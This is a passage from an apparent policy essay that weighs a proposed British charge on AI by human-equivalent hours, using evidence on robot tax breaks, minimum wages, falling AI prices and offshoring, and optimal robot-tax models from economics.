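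The calculation depends on the profit staying in Britain. A foreign supplier may book its share of the £5 elsewhere, and a multinational customer can move its saving abroad through royalties and licence fees. The international minimum tax on large companies may not catch much of this profit from American groups. BDO reports that the government will write the OECD's "Side-by-Side" package into British law, and under that package Britain largely leaves American groups' foreign profits to America's own minimum tax. Competition could also remove the £2.31. If every firm buys the software and cuts its prices, customers keep the saving, and the Treasury receives only the tax on whatever they buy with it.

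So the state could lose the full £3.28 on an hour of clerical work, but it loses nothing, and may even gain revenue, if the clerk finds another job at the same pay. If the clerk claims benefits instead, the state loses more than £3.28. The risk to revenue is greatest if AI displaces people permanently and the gains go to companies abroad. Some academics think Britain should prepare for something like this. The political scientist Ben Ansell warned of a "looming fiscal crisis" in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?* (Ansell, 2026), and Nedelkoska (2026), in *AI has entered the workforce*, argued that welfare states funded from salaries would need fundamental redesign, with more tax on technology profits.

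### Cutting the tax on jobs

Governments could close the tax gap between people and machines by taxing machines more or workers less. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, favours taxing workers less. He told the BBC in April 2026 that governments should abolish national insurance "over time" and instead tax corporate profits, which he expected AI to increase (Islam, *AI is flattening the jobs market for young people, says Sunak*). Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, which could benefit from his plan because it would spread the cost over every profitable company, while a robot tax would concentrate it on AI. His advisory roles are a reason to check his figures carefully, but they don't make the plan wrong.

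Employer national insurance would be hard to replace. It raises about £108 billion a year, 9 percent of tax receipts, according to Lewis Silkin's *AI and NICs* (2026), an article by a law firm that favours cutting it. Corporation tax also raises 9 percent, so the government would have to double its take from company profits to replace one with the other. That means a main rate of around 50 percent unless profits grow enormously. The shortfall would be larger if Sunak meant to abolish employees' contributions as well. Growth would cover little of it, since Lewis Silkin estimates that an extra 1 percent of GDP would bring in only about £10 billion.

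Some countries manage with little or no payroll tax. It provides 1 percent of revenue in Denmark, which relies more on income tax, and none in New Zealand, which relies more on consumption taxes. Denmark still taxes workers' pay heavily, but the employee pays the tax instead of the employer. Moving the tax from employer to employee in this way would reduce the cost of employing a clerk on the legal minimum wage, but it would also reduce the clerk's take-home pay.

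The evidence suggests that cuts to employer contributions work best for low-paid staff. Lewis Silkin cites Austrian modelling in which a cut for the lowest-paid fifth of workers raised employment by 0.4 percent. In a Hungarian study, more productive firms passed such a cut on as higher pay, while less productive ones, which tend to recruit from the unemployed, hired more people. Lewis Silkin suggests starting with employees under about 24. Britain already exempts most pay of under-21s and of apprentices under 25, so the benefit would go mainly to 21- to 23-year-olds in ordinary jobs. They are close to the age group whose hiring has suffered most in the American data. Employing a 22-year-old clerk on the National Living Wage would cost £2,968 less a year.

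Progress would raise VAT, corporation tax and capital gains tax, and could use the money for a tax credit for people in work. It says firms would then face the same tax rate whether they used people or machines. But these increases would leave employer national insurance unchanged, so the claim holds only if the government also cuts that tax or sets the credit high enough to offset it.

### "Back humans, tax robots"

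James Reed, who has run the recruitment company Reed for almost 35 years, wants to tax robots and cut the tax on employing people. In *Tax the robots to fix our jobs crisis* (Reed, 2026), he called on the government to reverse its £25 billion increase in employer national insurance. Two weeks later, on his company's website, Reed (2026) said that clients began cancelling hiring plans within a week of the increase being announced, and that graduate vacancies on his site had fallen from 180,000 to 50,000 in four years. Recruiters earn fees when firms hire, so he has an interest in cheaper labour, but he also sees employers' decisions earlier than official statisticians do.

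Radclyffe argues that the technology should be taxed because "taxation follows wealth", and wealth is now accumulating in technology companies worth more than a trillion dollars. He suggests either a surcharge on firms that replace people with machines or a levy on AI services "rather like VAT". The levy would need to differ from VAT in that businesses could not reclaim it. Otherwise, most of them would pay nothing and the tax gap would stay the same.

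Reed's favourite example is weaker than his general point. He complained to the BBC that Britain taxes employers who hire young people to collect glasses in pub gardens but does not tax robots, as GMX's *Employment expert calls for robot tax to protect human jobs from AI* reported. A pub that hires a 19-year-old for this job pays no employer national insurance. He is right about a 22-year-old, and the increase he objects to also lowered the earnings threshold for the tax from £9,100 to £5,000. The pub used to pay no employer national insurance on a 22-year-old part-timer earning £9,100 a year and now pays £615.

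In his June column, Reed proposed to pay for the £25 billion tax cut by ending the "triple lock", the guarantee that raises state pensions every year, and by reforming welfare. A robot tax could not easily fund the cut instead. At £3.28 per human-equivalent hour, it would raise £25 billion only once AI did the work of about 3.9 million full-time clerks. If those clerks had no other jobs, the money would only replace the tax they and their employers had stopped paying.

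## Would a charge slow the adoption of AI?

Radclyffe wanted the charge to "throttle" the adoption of AI as well as raise money. No country has charged firms for the human hours that AI replaces, so the nearest evidence comes from South Korea's 2018 cut to a tax break for robots, American tax breaks for machinery, and rises in the minimum wage. Each of these changed the cost of a machine relative to a worker, but by much less than Radclyffe's charge might. At £12.71 per human-equivalent hour, software that now costs £5 for an hour of a clerk's work would cost three and a half times as much.

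### South Korea's smaller tax break for robots

In August 2017 the government of South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, said it would reduce a tax break for firms that buy automation equipment. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) described the plan as a first move that might slow automation. Progress still calls it the world's first robot tax.

Korea reduced a tax break for automation rather than taxing robots. Since 2002 firms had been able to subtract part of the price of automated equipment from their corporation tax. By 2017 small firms could subtract 7 percent, medium-sized firms 5 percent and large firms 3 percent. From 2018 the government cut the rate to 3 percent for medium-sized firms and 1 percent for large firms, and kept it at 7 percent for small firms. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots then got $3,000 off its tax bill instead of $5,000.

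Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, treated the cut as a natural experiment, comparing robot installations in Korean industries with those in the same Japanese industries from 2014 to 2021. Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026) contains a fuller version of the study. The two countries had followed similar trends before the cut, but afterwards Korean industries installed about 30 percent fewer robots a year than would be expected from the Japanese figures. The estimate is imprecise, and given its standard error, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 50 percent. The researchers also found a fall using a second statistical method, but it was too small relative to its uncertainty to rule out chance.

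Thirty percent is a surprisingly large drop for a change worth 2 percent of the purchase price, or about $440 on an average Korean-made robot. At the same time, the government also cut big Korean companies' tax credits for research and safety equipment, and the very largest faced a different rate of corporation tax. The comparison with Japan can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the change to the robot credit.

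Still, small tax changes have affected investment in other cases. Braun cites a study finding that the end of a 40 percent first-year write-off reduced investment by 17 to 20 percent. In Braun's example, such a write-off is worth about $1,800 on a $100,000 purchase, close to what the medium-sized Korean firm lost. Conversely, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms in Japan eligible for a tax credit on productivity-enhancing equipment adopted more robots.

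The effect on Korean jobs is less clear. The 2025 summary reported that the affected firms hired more people. In the 2026 version, the average change in employment is too small to distinguish from zero, and employment rose only at firms with easy access to finance, by about 4 percent. Total staff costs at those firms did not rise significantly, so the extra workers were probably low-paid. Firms short of finance cut their overall investment and did not hire more people to make up for it. Braun also describes a separate study of the same reform by Kang and colleagues, which found 3.8 percent more employment at mid-sized firms but lower earnings per worker.

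Sales and profits rose at the better-financed firms after the cut. Braun takes this as a sign that the credit had led them to buy robots that were barely worth having. That would help explain why so small a change had such a large effect, because a 2 percent price rise deters only buyers who stood to gain very little. A firm that can save £9.23 an hour by replacing a clerk with £5 software has a much stronger reason to buy. Korea also had more robots per worker than any other country, so it may have had unusually many that were barely worth having. Its experience supports Radclyffe's belief that firms respond to taxes on machines, but doesn't show what rate he would need for office software.

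### Cheaper machines in American factories

If making robots more expensive slows automation, tax breaks that make machines cheaper should speed it up. Since 2001 the United States has offered "bonus depreciation", which lets firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner than the ordinary rules allow. It helps most with equipment that firms would otherwise have to deduct over many years.

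Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, used that difference to measure the policy's effect. They used confidential census records for 1997 to 2011 to compare the third of manufacturing plants that gained most from the tax break with the other two-thirds. The first group raised its investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others, and by 2011 had 7.8 percent more capital. Its employment had also grown relative to the other plants, by 9.5 percent overall and by 11.5 percent among production workers, who were the most likely to operate the machines.

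A cheaper machine affects employment in two ways. It gives the plant a reason to replace people with machines, which economists call the substitution effect. It also lowers the plant's costs, so the plant can sell more and needs more of every input, including workers, which is called the scale effect. Curtis and colleagues estimated that the scale effect alone increased the use of all inputs by 10 percent and explained 90 percent of the extra demand for production workers. The rest arose because machines and production workers were complements, meaning that more of one made the other more useful.

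The finding supports Radclyffe's case by confirming that tax affects how much equipment firms buy, but weakens it by suggesting that a tax on equipment can reduce employment. If Britain taxed British Rototherm's welding arms, the company might buy fewer arms, win fewer orders and need fewer welders.

The result is weaker evidence about office AI. Bonus depreciation covered most factory equipment, much of which is useless without an operator, whereas software that fills in a questionnaire mainly needs someone to check it. The data also end in 2011, long before ChatGPT. At the plants that gained most, average earnings fell by 2.7 percent because they hired more young and less educated workers. Productivity did not rise at those plants, whereas it rises sharply in an office that gets two weeks of data entry done in 20 seconds.

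Even in the United States, firms may substitute machines for workers more readily as time passes. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato studied the same kind of tax break across local labour markets, and their results imply that a 1 percent fall in the relative cost of machines can eventually raise the ratio of machines to workers by more than 1 percent. Local employment still rose overall, but a government that judged a charge on AI by its first year or two could underestimate how much firms would eventually change how they work in response.

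### Dearer workers

A rise in the minimum wage makes low-paid workers more expensive relative to machines, which is the opposite of what Radclyffe's charge would do. Researchers have many such rises to study.

Lordan and Neumark (2018), in *People versus machines*, studied Americans with no more than a high school education between 1980 and 2015. They scored each occupation by how much of it consisted of routine tasks, as opposed to unpredictable physical work or abstract thinking, and called the top third "automatable". They compared states and years with different minimum wages. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of low-skilled jobs by 0.31 percentage points, from about 30 percent. The fall in manufacturing was 0.73 points. They found no effect in finance, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

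The method counts jobs rather than machines, so employers who shut a production line or moved it abroad would reduce the automatable share, just as those who bought robots would.

Lordan (2019), in *People versus machines in the UK*, repeated the analysis for 1994 to 2017 with a narrower group, workers with few qualifications in the lowest-paid occupations. A 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced the automatable share of their jobs by 0.11 percentage points, or about one job in 900. The effect was 0.29 points in manufacturing and 0.10 in banking and finance, and roughly doubled in the later years. The British result is less reliable than the American one because Britain has no regional minimum wages to compare, so Lordan relied mainly on changes over time.

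A 10 percent rise in the National Living Wage adds about £1.46 an hour to the cost of a clerk, including employer national insurance. A charge of £1.46 per human-equivalent hour would make software more expensive relative to the clerk by the same amount. If employers responded to the two equally, Lordan's estimate implies that the charge would keep about one low-paid job in 900 in automatable work. This is a rough guide at best, because the software of 1994 to 2017 could do far less of a clerk's job than today's software can. Scaling the result up to a charge of £12.71 would be unreliable, because that would be equivalent to raising the cost of the clerk by almost 90 percent, and no minimum wage in either study rose by anything like that in one step.

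More recent research has measured robot adoption directly. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Robert Seamans and three co-authors, found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage made American manufacturers about 8 percent more likely to adopt industrial robots. This increase is relative, so if 100 firms in 10,000 would have bought their first robot anyway, about 108 would after the rise.

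The study covers about 240,000 firms between 1992 and 2021, according to Lichtenberg's *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs* (2026). The researchers identified adopters from customs records of imported robots. In their most convincing test, they compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which share a local economy but not a minimum wage, and estimated the increase at 8.4 percent. Lichtenberg also describes studies from Turkey, China and Germany that found more robot adoption after minimum wages rose. In the American study, the researchers did not follow the workers, so they can't say how many lost their jobs.

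Together these studies are good evidence that relative cost influences automation. They also suggest that ordinary changes in cost have modest effects, at least for machines that cost tens of thousands of dollars and take months to install.

### The falling price of AI

Robot prices change slowly, so a tax on robots remains a deterrent for years. AI prices have fallen much faster. OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of input when it opened access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020. By early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), customers could get comparable or better quality for $0.10, a 600-fold fall in under six years. The decline sped up from May 2024, when competition between suppliers replaced technical progress as its main cause.

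A 600-fold fall spread evenly over six years is a drop of about 8.5 percent a month, or two-thirds a year. A 3 percent tax, like the revenue part of Casar's bill, would add 15p to the £5 software. If the software's price fell at that rate, the price including tax would be back to £5 in about ten days, or in about a month with a 10 percent tax.

Finished office software may not get cheaper as fast as tokens, because its price also covers sales staff, support and profit. Radclyffe bases his price on the minimum wage, regardless of what he pays for tokens. Even if software prices fell by only 20 percent a year, the drop would offset a 3 percent tax in under two months and a 10 percent tax in about five.

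The table shows the cost of an hour of the clerk's work if the price of the £5 software follows token prices and the clerk's pay stays the same.

| Cost per human-equivalent hour | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, no charge | £5.00 | £1.72 | £0.59 | £0.20 |
| Software with a 3 percent tax | £5.15 | £1.77 | £0.61 | £0.21 |
| Software with a £12.71 charge | £17.71 | £14.43 | £13.30 | £12.91 |
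| Clerk on the National Living Wage | £14.23 | £14.23 | £14.23 | £14.23 |

Parliament could raise the tax rate as prices fell, but keeping the software at £5.15 would take a rate of about 200 percent after one year and 770 percent after two.

A charge per human-equivalent hour, by contrast, doesn't depend on the supplier's price, so even a free program would cost the firm £12.71 for each hour of work it took over. The firm would still save money by replacing the clerk once the software cost less than £1.52 an hour. If its price fell as fast as token prices, the £5 software would reach that point in just over 13 months. A charge of £14.23 would remove any saving from replacing this clerk, but the firm could still save by replacing better-paid staff.

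The 600-fold figure is for a fixed level of quality. Many firms prefer the newest model, which costs more and may use many more tokens on a long task. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers to models from many companies. It found that, overall, usage differed little with price. Hobbyists chose cheap models, but businesses with important tasks paid for expensive ones, often because the cost was tiny compared with the value of the work. For example, code that saves a programmer an hour is worth far more than a few dollars of tokens.

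If British firms behave the same way, a small tax on tokens would bring in steady revenue and hardly affect adoption. But the evidence is indirect. The OpenRouter figures compare models that differ in quality as well as price, so customers may choose an expensive model because it is better, and would perhaps use less AI if all prices rose. The customers are also mostly people who already build things with AI, not office managers deciding whether to start using it.

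For firms that have not adopted AI, price may matter less than confidence in using the technology, which many Welsh businesses lacked in the survey that Senedd Research described. A charge would give these firms another reason to wait, but Radclyffe needs to slow down the firms that are already replacing clerks. Those firms know how to use the software and have seen what it saves, so only a large charge is likely to stop them.

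### Buying the work from abroad

A large charge gives firms a reason to have the work done in another country. Kobie makes this objection to Radclyffe's proposal because AI doesn't have to be based in Britain. She compares AI with the car industry, arguing that production would still have moved overseas, "only faster", if the government had discouraged factories from using robots.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, makes the same argument about a South Korean dispute over Hyundai's humanoid robots. It thinks slower adoption will not preserve domestic jobs in the long run, because investment will go to countries where firms can raise productivity more quickly. Evidence from the Korean tax change only partly supports this. Firms short of finance cut their investment at home, but the researchers did not measure whether any of it went abroad.

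Relocation is less of a threat if only the computers are abroad, because Britain could charge the firm that uses the AI, wherever the supplier is, the way it already collects VAT on imported services. A company in Cardiff that bought 75 human-equivalent hours from a supplier in California would report them on its tax return and owe £953, the same as if it had bought them from Radclyffe.

VAT works well partly because most firms reclaim it and so have little to gain by cheating. They could not reclaim Radclyffe's charge, so they would have a strong reason not to report robot hours. Progress mentions a higher rate of VAT on technologies that threaten jobs, but most firms would reclaim that too.

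A company can avoid a charge on AI users by sending the whole task abroad. Suppose the Cardiff company dismisses its clerk and sends its questionnaires to an office-services firm in another country. The foreign firm fills them in with the same £5 software and adds a £2 fee. Because the Cardiff company is buying completed questionnaires rather than AI, it doesn't owe the charge, and it pays £7 for each hour of the clerk's work instead of £17.71. The clerk has lost the job, the Treasury collects nothing, and the work costs £2 more than it would have if Britain had no charge.

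In this example, the charge would have to be more than £9.23 an hour to save the clerk's job, but anything above £2 would drive the work abroad. The gap would be narrower for work that is difficult to send abroad because it involves confidential records, such as hospital patients' notes, or has to be closely coordinated with colleagues' work. But the form-filling that Radclyffe's software does is among the easiest office work to move.

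Parliament could extend the charge to finished work that firms buy from abroad. HMRC would then need to know whether a person or a machine had done the work, and it has no power to inspect an office in Manila or Bangalore. Charging all imported office work would avoid this problem, but it would also tax work done by people, and foreign governments would reasonably call it a tariff.

A British company whose customers are abroad would still be at a disadvantage. If it bids for a contract that involves 10,000 human-equivalent hours of AI work, the charge adds £127,100 to its costs, while a rival in Dublin pays nothing. VAT avoids this problem because exporters generally charge none on foreign sales and can reclaim what they paid on their purchases. A similar refund for AI would protect exporters, but the charge would no longer slow their automation. It would then fall mainly on organisations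 that serve British customers and can't easily move, such as hospitals, councils and local solicitors.

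## Would slower adoption leave people better off?

A firm that keeps a clerk when it could buy £5 software gives up £9.23 for every hour of work, and its owners, customers or other staff go without most of that money. Radclyffe's fourth premise is that the benefits of slower adoption outweigh such losses. Economists have modelled this question for years, mostly for factory robots. Several favour a tax on machines, but most of the rates they recommend are below 20 percent and fall over time. Radclyffe's charge could be many times the price of the software.

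### The case for leaving machines untaxed

The standard argument against a robot tax is a theorem that Diamond and Mirrlees published in 1971, in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I*. They considered a government that wants to help poorer people but can't give each person the right sum of money, so it has to use taxes that distort people's choices, such as taxes on wages and goods. They showed that even this government should not distort how firms produce. Firms should make as much as they can from the available labour, machines and materials, and the government should redistribute through taxes on what people earn and buy.

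The reasoning is short. Suppose the economy could produce more with the same resources. The government could then cut the tax on something people buy and use the spare output to meet the extra demand. People would be better off, so the wasteful arrangement can't have been the best one. In the paper's algebra, the condition for avoiding waste is

*f<sub>k</sub> = g<sub>k</sub> for every good k,*

where the two sides are the rates at which private firms and the public sector can turn that good into others. If one of them could get more out of an hour of labour than the other, moving the hour would raise total output.

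Software that fills in forms is an input to production, like steel or electricity. *Optimal Inefficient Production* lists free trade and leaving such inputs untaxed among the policies that economists have drawn from the theorem. If a charge leads a firm to keep a clerk on an hour of work that £5 of software could do, the economy saves £5 but loses whatever else the clerk would have done in that hour.

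The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The government must be able to tax or subsidise every good and every kind of labour at its own rate, and must set those rates as well as possible. Firms must compete, and doubling their inputs must double their output, so that nobody earns pure profits. Diamond and Mirrlees call this second assumption critical. Markets must also clear, so every clerk who looks for work finds it.

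Britain doesn't meet these conditions. HMRC taxes a clerk and an electrician the same if both earn £25,000, and has no special rate for people whose jobs software is taking over. The models that favour a robot tax assume gaps like this one.

### Workers who can't change occupation

Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, divide workers into routine and non-routine. They define a robot as anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, which would include much office software. In their model, the tax authority can see what people earn but not which group they belong to.

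The government can only top up low earnings so far before some better-paid workers cut their hours to qualify. If it gave a large top-up to anyone who earned £25,000, a clerk on the National Living Wage would have to work full time to earn that much, but an engineer on £40 an hour could earn it in 625 hours, so some engineers would work less and claim the top-up. A robot tax raises demand for clerks and lowers demand for engineers, which narrows the gap in their pay. The government can then give clerks a larger top-up before engineers start cutting their hours to claim it.

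The tax falls over time because, in the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can't change it later. Helping today's clerks doesn't affect a choice they have already made, but generous help for future clerks would draw school leavers into work that machines are taking over. In the 2020 revision of the paper, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next, 0.6 percent in the third, and zero once the older generation has retired.

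A government would struggle to keep to that timetable. At the end of each decade, some routine workers will be too old to switch, and ministers will be tempted to extend the tax for their sake. If young people expect an extension, they have less reason to avoid routine work. Radclyffe wants his charge only to "manage the transition", but ministers would be tempted to extend it for the same reason.

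The model also works only if young people have a safe occupation to choose, and AI may not leave them one. Klein Teeselink found that employment in Britain had suffered mainly in high-wage occupations, and the Stanford payroll study found the harm to employment among workers in their early twenties. A tax designed to keep older clerks employed until they retire does little for young people who can't get a first job.

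Rebelo and colleagues also reject the reason Gates gave in 2017 for a robot tax. In their model, automation increases total tax revenue, so the government has no lost payroll tax to replace.

### Calculating a rate from pay gaps

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from the same limit on income tax, but they don't sort workers into two groups or assume much about how firms use robots. They show that the best tax depends on a few things that researchers can measure. For each level of income, the formula multiplies four terms, and the results are added up across the population:

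*marginal income tax rate × (earnings ÷ spending on robots) × response of working hours to pay × widening of pay gaps when robots increase*

The last term matters most because if robots reduced everyone's pay by the same proportion, relative pay gaps would stay the same and the best tax would be zero, however far pay fell.

Costinot and Werning applied the formula to evidence on American factory robots and obtained a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent in their April 2022 version. Dizikes (2022) reports in *Should we tax robots?* that the range in the published paper is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". He and Costinot set no end date for the tax, but it may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then adds less to inequality.

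The rate could be higher for AI, since these figures are based on industrial robots between 1990 and 2007. To find out, researchers would need a comparable estimate of how AI changes pay at each income level, but the British studies so far mostly measure hiring.

### Workers who can't borrow

In both of those models, making the distribution fairer means losing some output. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that a tax can be worthwhile even if the government doesn't value equality.

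A displaced worker's income typically falls sharply, then partly recovers over several years. Displaced workers would like to borrow against their later income, but lenders are wary of people between jobs, so a pound this year is worth much more to these workers than a pound in ten years. Firms weigh present costs against future profits at the market interest rate, which ignores how short of money workers are after a layoff. Slower automation gives displaced workers more income in those early years.

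The best tax in this model starts at roughly 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of a 0.80 percent rise in consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent, which leaves an overall gain of 0.20 percent. Beraja and Zorzi put the overall gain at 4 percent in an earlier working paper, so the benefit is sensitive to the details of the model.

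If the government could give displaced workers enough money to get through the years of low income, the argument for the tax would disappear. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that matching the tax's benefit with wage supplements would cost about $20,000 for the average displaced worker.

### How gradual the change should be

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study the automation of routine American jobs, including clerical work, from the mid-1980s. By 2007, the pay of people who had held such jobs in 1985 had grown 16 percent less than that of similar workers. Lehr and Restrepo infer that only about 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to unaffected work each year. For a single occupation, their formula is roughly

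*tax rate = (pay of workers still in the job ÷ spending on the machines) × extra value of a pound to those workers × percentage fall in their pay when machine use rises by 1 percent.*

Suppose an occupation's total pay equals the spending on machines, a pound is worth 20 percent more to its workers than to the average person, and 1 percent more machine use cuts their pay by 0.5 percent. The tax is then 1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. It shrinks as people leave the occupation, because fewer remain to benefit.

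With real data, the tax starts at 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risks, and then declines. In the most cautious version, the tax on technology that replaces clerks is 4.5 percent in 1996, ten years after automation begins. If workers respond strongly to better pay elsewhere, the tax has to end sooner, because supporting pay in a declining job gives workers less reason to leave.

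In the model, when workers can save, the best policy keeps the machines out entirely for about five years so that people can prepare. A small tax is enough to do this only because the early machines are barely cheaper than the workers. They take about 20 years to reach a cost saving of 30 percent. Software that does £953 of work for £50 is 95 percent cheaper on its first day, so only an enormous tax would keep it out. The result therefore supports Radclyffe's proposal less strongly than it seems to.

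A high tax also wastes far more than a low one. If software costs £50, a 5 percent tax deters only customers who value the work at between £50 and £52.50, so each lost sale costs the economy at most £2.50. A £953 charge deters customers who value the work at up to £1,003, so it can block uses worth hundreds of pounds more than they cost. The Treasury collects nothing from these lost sales.

Lehr and Restrepo distinguish a tax on automation from slower technical progress, which makes every machine less productive and raises no revenue. They estimate that if automation technology had advanced at half the speed, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even with no tax in place. In their model, the best approach is to let the technology improve as fast as it can and tax its use lightly for a time.

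### The AI layoff trap

The newest argument for a tax is that firms can hurt themselves by automating, because their workers are also customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) develops this argument for an industry of competing firms.

Suppose ten firms compete, and one replaces an employee on £25,000 a year with AI that costs £7,500. The firm saves £17,500. The employee recovers 30 percent of the old pay through benefits or another job, leaving £17,500 less to spend. If the employee would have spent half of that on the industry's products, the ten firms lose £8,750 in sales between them. The firm that automated the job loses only £875, and its rivals lose the rest.

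Automation also has set-up costs, which rise as a firm moves on to harder jobs. Each firm keeps automating until the set-up cost for the next job reaches £16,625, which is the £17,500 saving less the firm's own £875 of lost sales. The ten firms would make more profit together if they all stopped at £8,750. But a firm that stopped there alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and would give up savings of its own. An agreement to hold back would collapse for the same reason.

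The best tax equals the damage that a firm does to its rivals:

*tax per job = share of income spent on the industry's products × share of pay not recovered × wage × (1 − 1 ÷ number of firms)*

In this example it is 0.5 × 0.7 × £25,000 × 0.9, or £7,875. With a very large number of firms, it approaches 35 percent of the wage, or £334 for Radclyffe's 75-hour spreadsheet. A tax on profits would not work because it takes the same share whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable decision stays the same.

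The tax should last as long as displaced workers remain poorer. If they recover all their pay, the tax falls to zero. If they move to better-paid jobs, their extra spending benefits every firm, and the government should subsidise automation.

The argument has a serious weakness because it includes the revenue that firms lose when demand falls but leaves out what customers gain from lower prices. Firms in the basic model always produce the same quantity, so when demand falls, prices fall and customers still get every product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge a similar problem in a version where AI raises output. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products, and it has no central bank to cut interest rates when spending falls.

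The values in the example, such as the 30 percent of pay recovered, are illustrations, not estimates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that layoffs are not yet large enough for the effect to show up in profits. The effect would also vary between firms. A Cardiff manufacturer that exports everything would lose almost no sales if its Welsh rivals laid people off, because those workers were never its customers.

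### The recommended rates and Radclyffe's charge

Suppose a supplier sells the spreadsheet, which would take a person 75 hours to make, for £50. The £953 charge based on those hours would be about 19 times the price.

| Model | Recommended tax | How long | On a £50 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Mirrlees | None | – | £0 |
| Rebelo and colleagues | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Three decades | £2.55 at first |
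| Costinot and Werning, published version | 1% to 3.7% | No end date, but may fall as robots spread | £0.50 to £1.85 |
| Beraja and Zorzi | About 5%, rising to 7% | About 25 years | £2.50 to £3.50 |
| Lehr and Restrepo | 7% to 16% at first | Declines over decades | £3.50 to £8 at first |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | 35% of the wage replaced | Until displaced workers recover their pay | £334 |
| Radclyffe's slogan taken literally | 100% of the minimum wage | Not stated | £953 |

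The percentages exaggerate the difference, because £50 is very little for so much work. The charge would be about 250 percent of the price if the software cost £5 an hour, or £375 in total, and 100 percent at Radclyffe's own price. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, machines eventually cost about 30 percent less than the workers they replace. A machine that did this spreadsheet would then cost about £667, and even their highest rate, 16 percent, would come to £107.

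Cheap software also displaces more work for each pound spent on it. A £667 machine that replaces £953 of wages displaces £1.43 of pay per pound, while £50 software that replaces the same wages displaces £19 of pay per pound, about 13 times as much. If each pound spent on AI also widened pay gaps 13 times as much as a pound spent on factory robots did, Costinot and Werning's top rate of 3.7 percent would rise to nearly 50 percent, or about £25 on this task. For their formula to produce 1,900 percent, the effect on pay gaps would have to be about 500 times as large.

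The case for a charge as high as £953 depends mostly on what happens to the clerk. Switching to the software uses £50 of computing and frees 75 hours of the clerk's time. Keeping the clerk on the spreadsheet is better for the economy only if those hours are worth less than £50, or about 67p an hour, in any other use. That could be true if the clerk wants to work and never finds another job, but it is very unlikely if the clerk is back at work within a few months or uses the time to look after children.

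A high charge could also be right if displaced workers became very poor and the government had no other way to help them. Lehr and Restrepo assume that a pound is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved. In their model, pay for workers who stay in an automated job falls to the cost of the machine, including tax. For this spreadsheet, that would be 67p an hour without a tax and only 77p with a 16 percent tax. British law forbids such pay, so the clerk would instead be out of work and depend on benefits. More generous benefits would weaken this argument for a high charge.

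The layoff trap model can also produce a charge this large. The 35 percent rate protects only profits. If the government valued workers' income as highly as profits, the formulas would add the 70 percent of pay that displaced workers don't recover, raising the charge to 105 percent of the wage, or £1,001. No firm in the model would then automate anything. But if displaced workers recovered 80 percent of their pay instead of 30 percent, the charge would fall to 30 percent of the wage, or £286. The model therefore supports Radclyffe's rate only if workers permanently lose most of their income and what customers gain from lower prices is left out.

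Nobody has shown that AI is doing this to British workers. If large numbers of them faced the lifelong unemployment Radclyffe warns of, a charge well above 16 percent would be easier to defend.

### Shiller, Summers and Seamans

Robert Shiller, a Nobel prize-winning economist at Yale, argued for a modest robot tax in a 2017 column, *Robotization Without Taxation?*. He thought the tax could be temporary and merely slow disruptive technology. The revenue could pay for wage insurance, which tops up people's income when they have to take a worse-paid job. Shiller also argued that a shortage of work damages whole communities, a harm that firms ignore when they automate.

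The later models mostly support Shiller on how large the tax should be and on making it temporary. They don't cover his point about communities, because they measure only people's losses in income and consumption. If work also gives people a place in society, the best tax is higher than the models' estimates, though nobody has reliably estimated how much higher.

In a reply to Gates the same year, Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called taxing robots "protectionism against progress". He asked why a government would single out robots when check-in kiosks and word processors had saved labour too. He imagined 50 people who could build robots to do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from doing so, and Summers thought it plainly better to have the extra output and use ordinary taxes and benefits to compensate the workers who lost their jobs.

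Summers's argument is strongest against a high charge, since a tax of a few percent would hardly reduce the extra output. It also depends on the compensation being paid. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for every dollar of pay lost to trade. Officials find it hard to tell whether someone lost work because of trade or for another reason, and they would have the same trouble with AI. A tax on the technology helps the affected workers without anyone having to identify them.

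Robert Seamans, who co-wrote the American study of minimum wages and robots, objected to robot taxes in *Tax Not the Robots*, a 2021 article for Brookings. He argued that robots often make workers more productive, so taxing robots could hurt the people the tax was meant to protect. The American factories that hired more production workers after a tax break for machinery are evidence for his argument. The models in the table don't refute it, because their premise is that the machine replaces workers in the taxed job.

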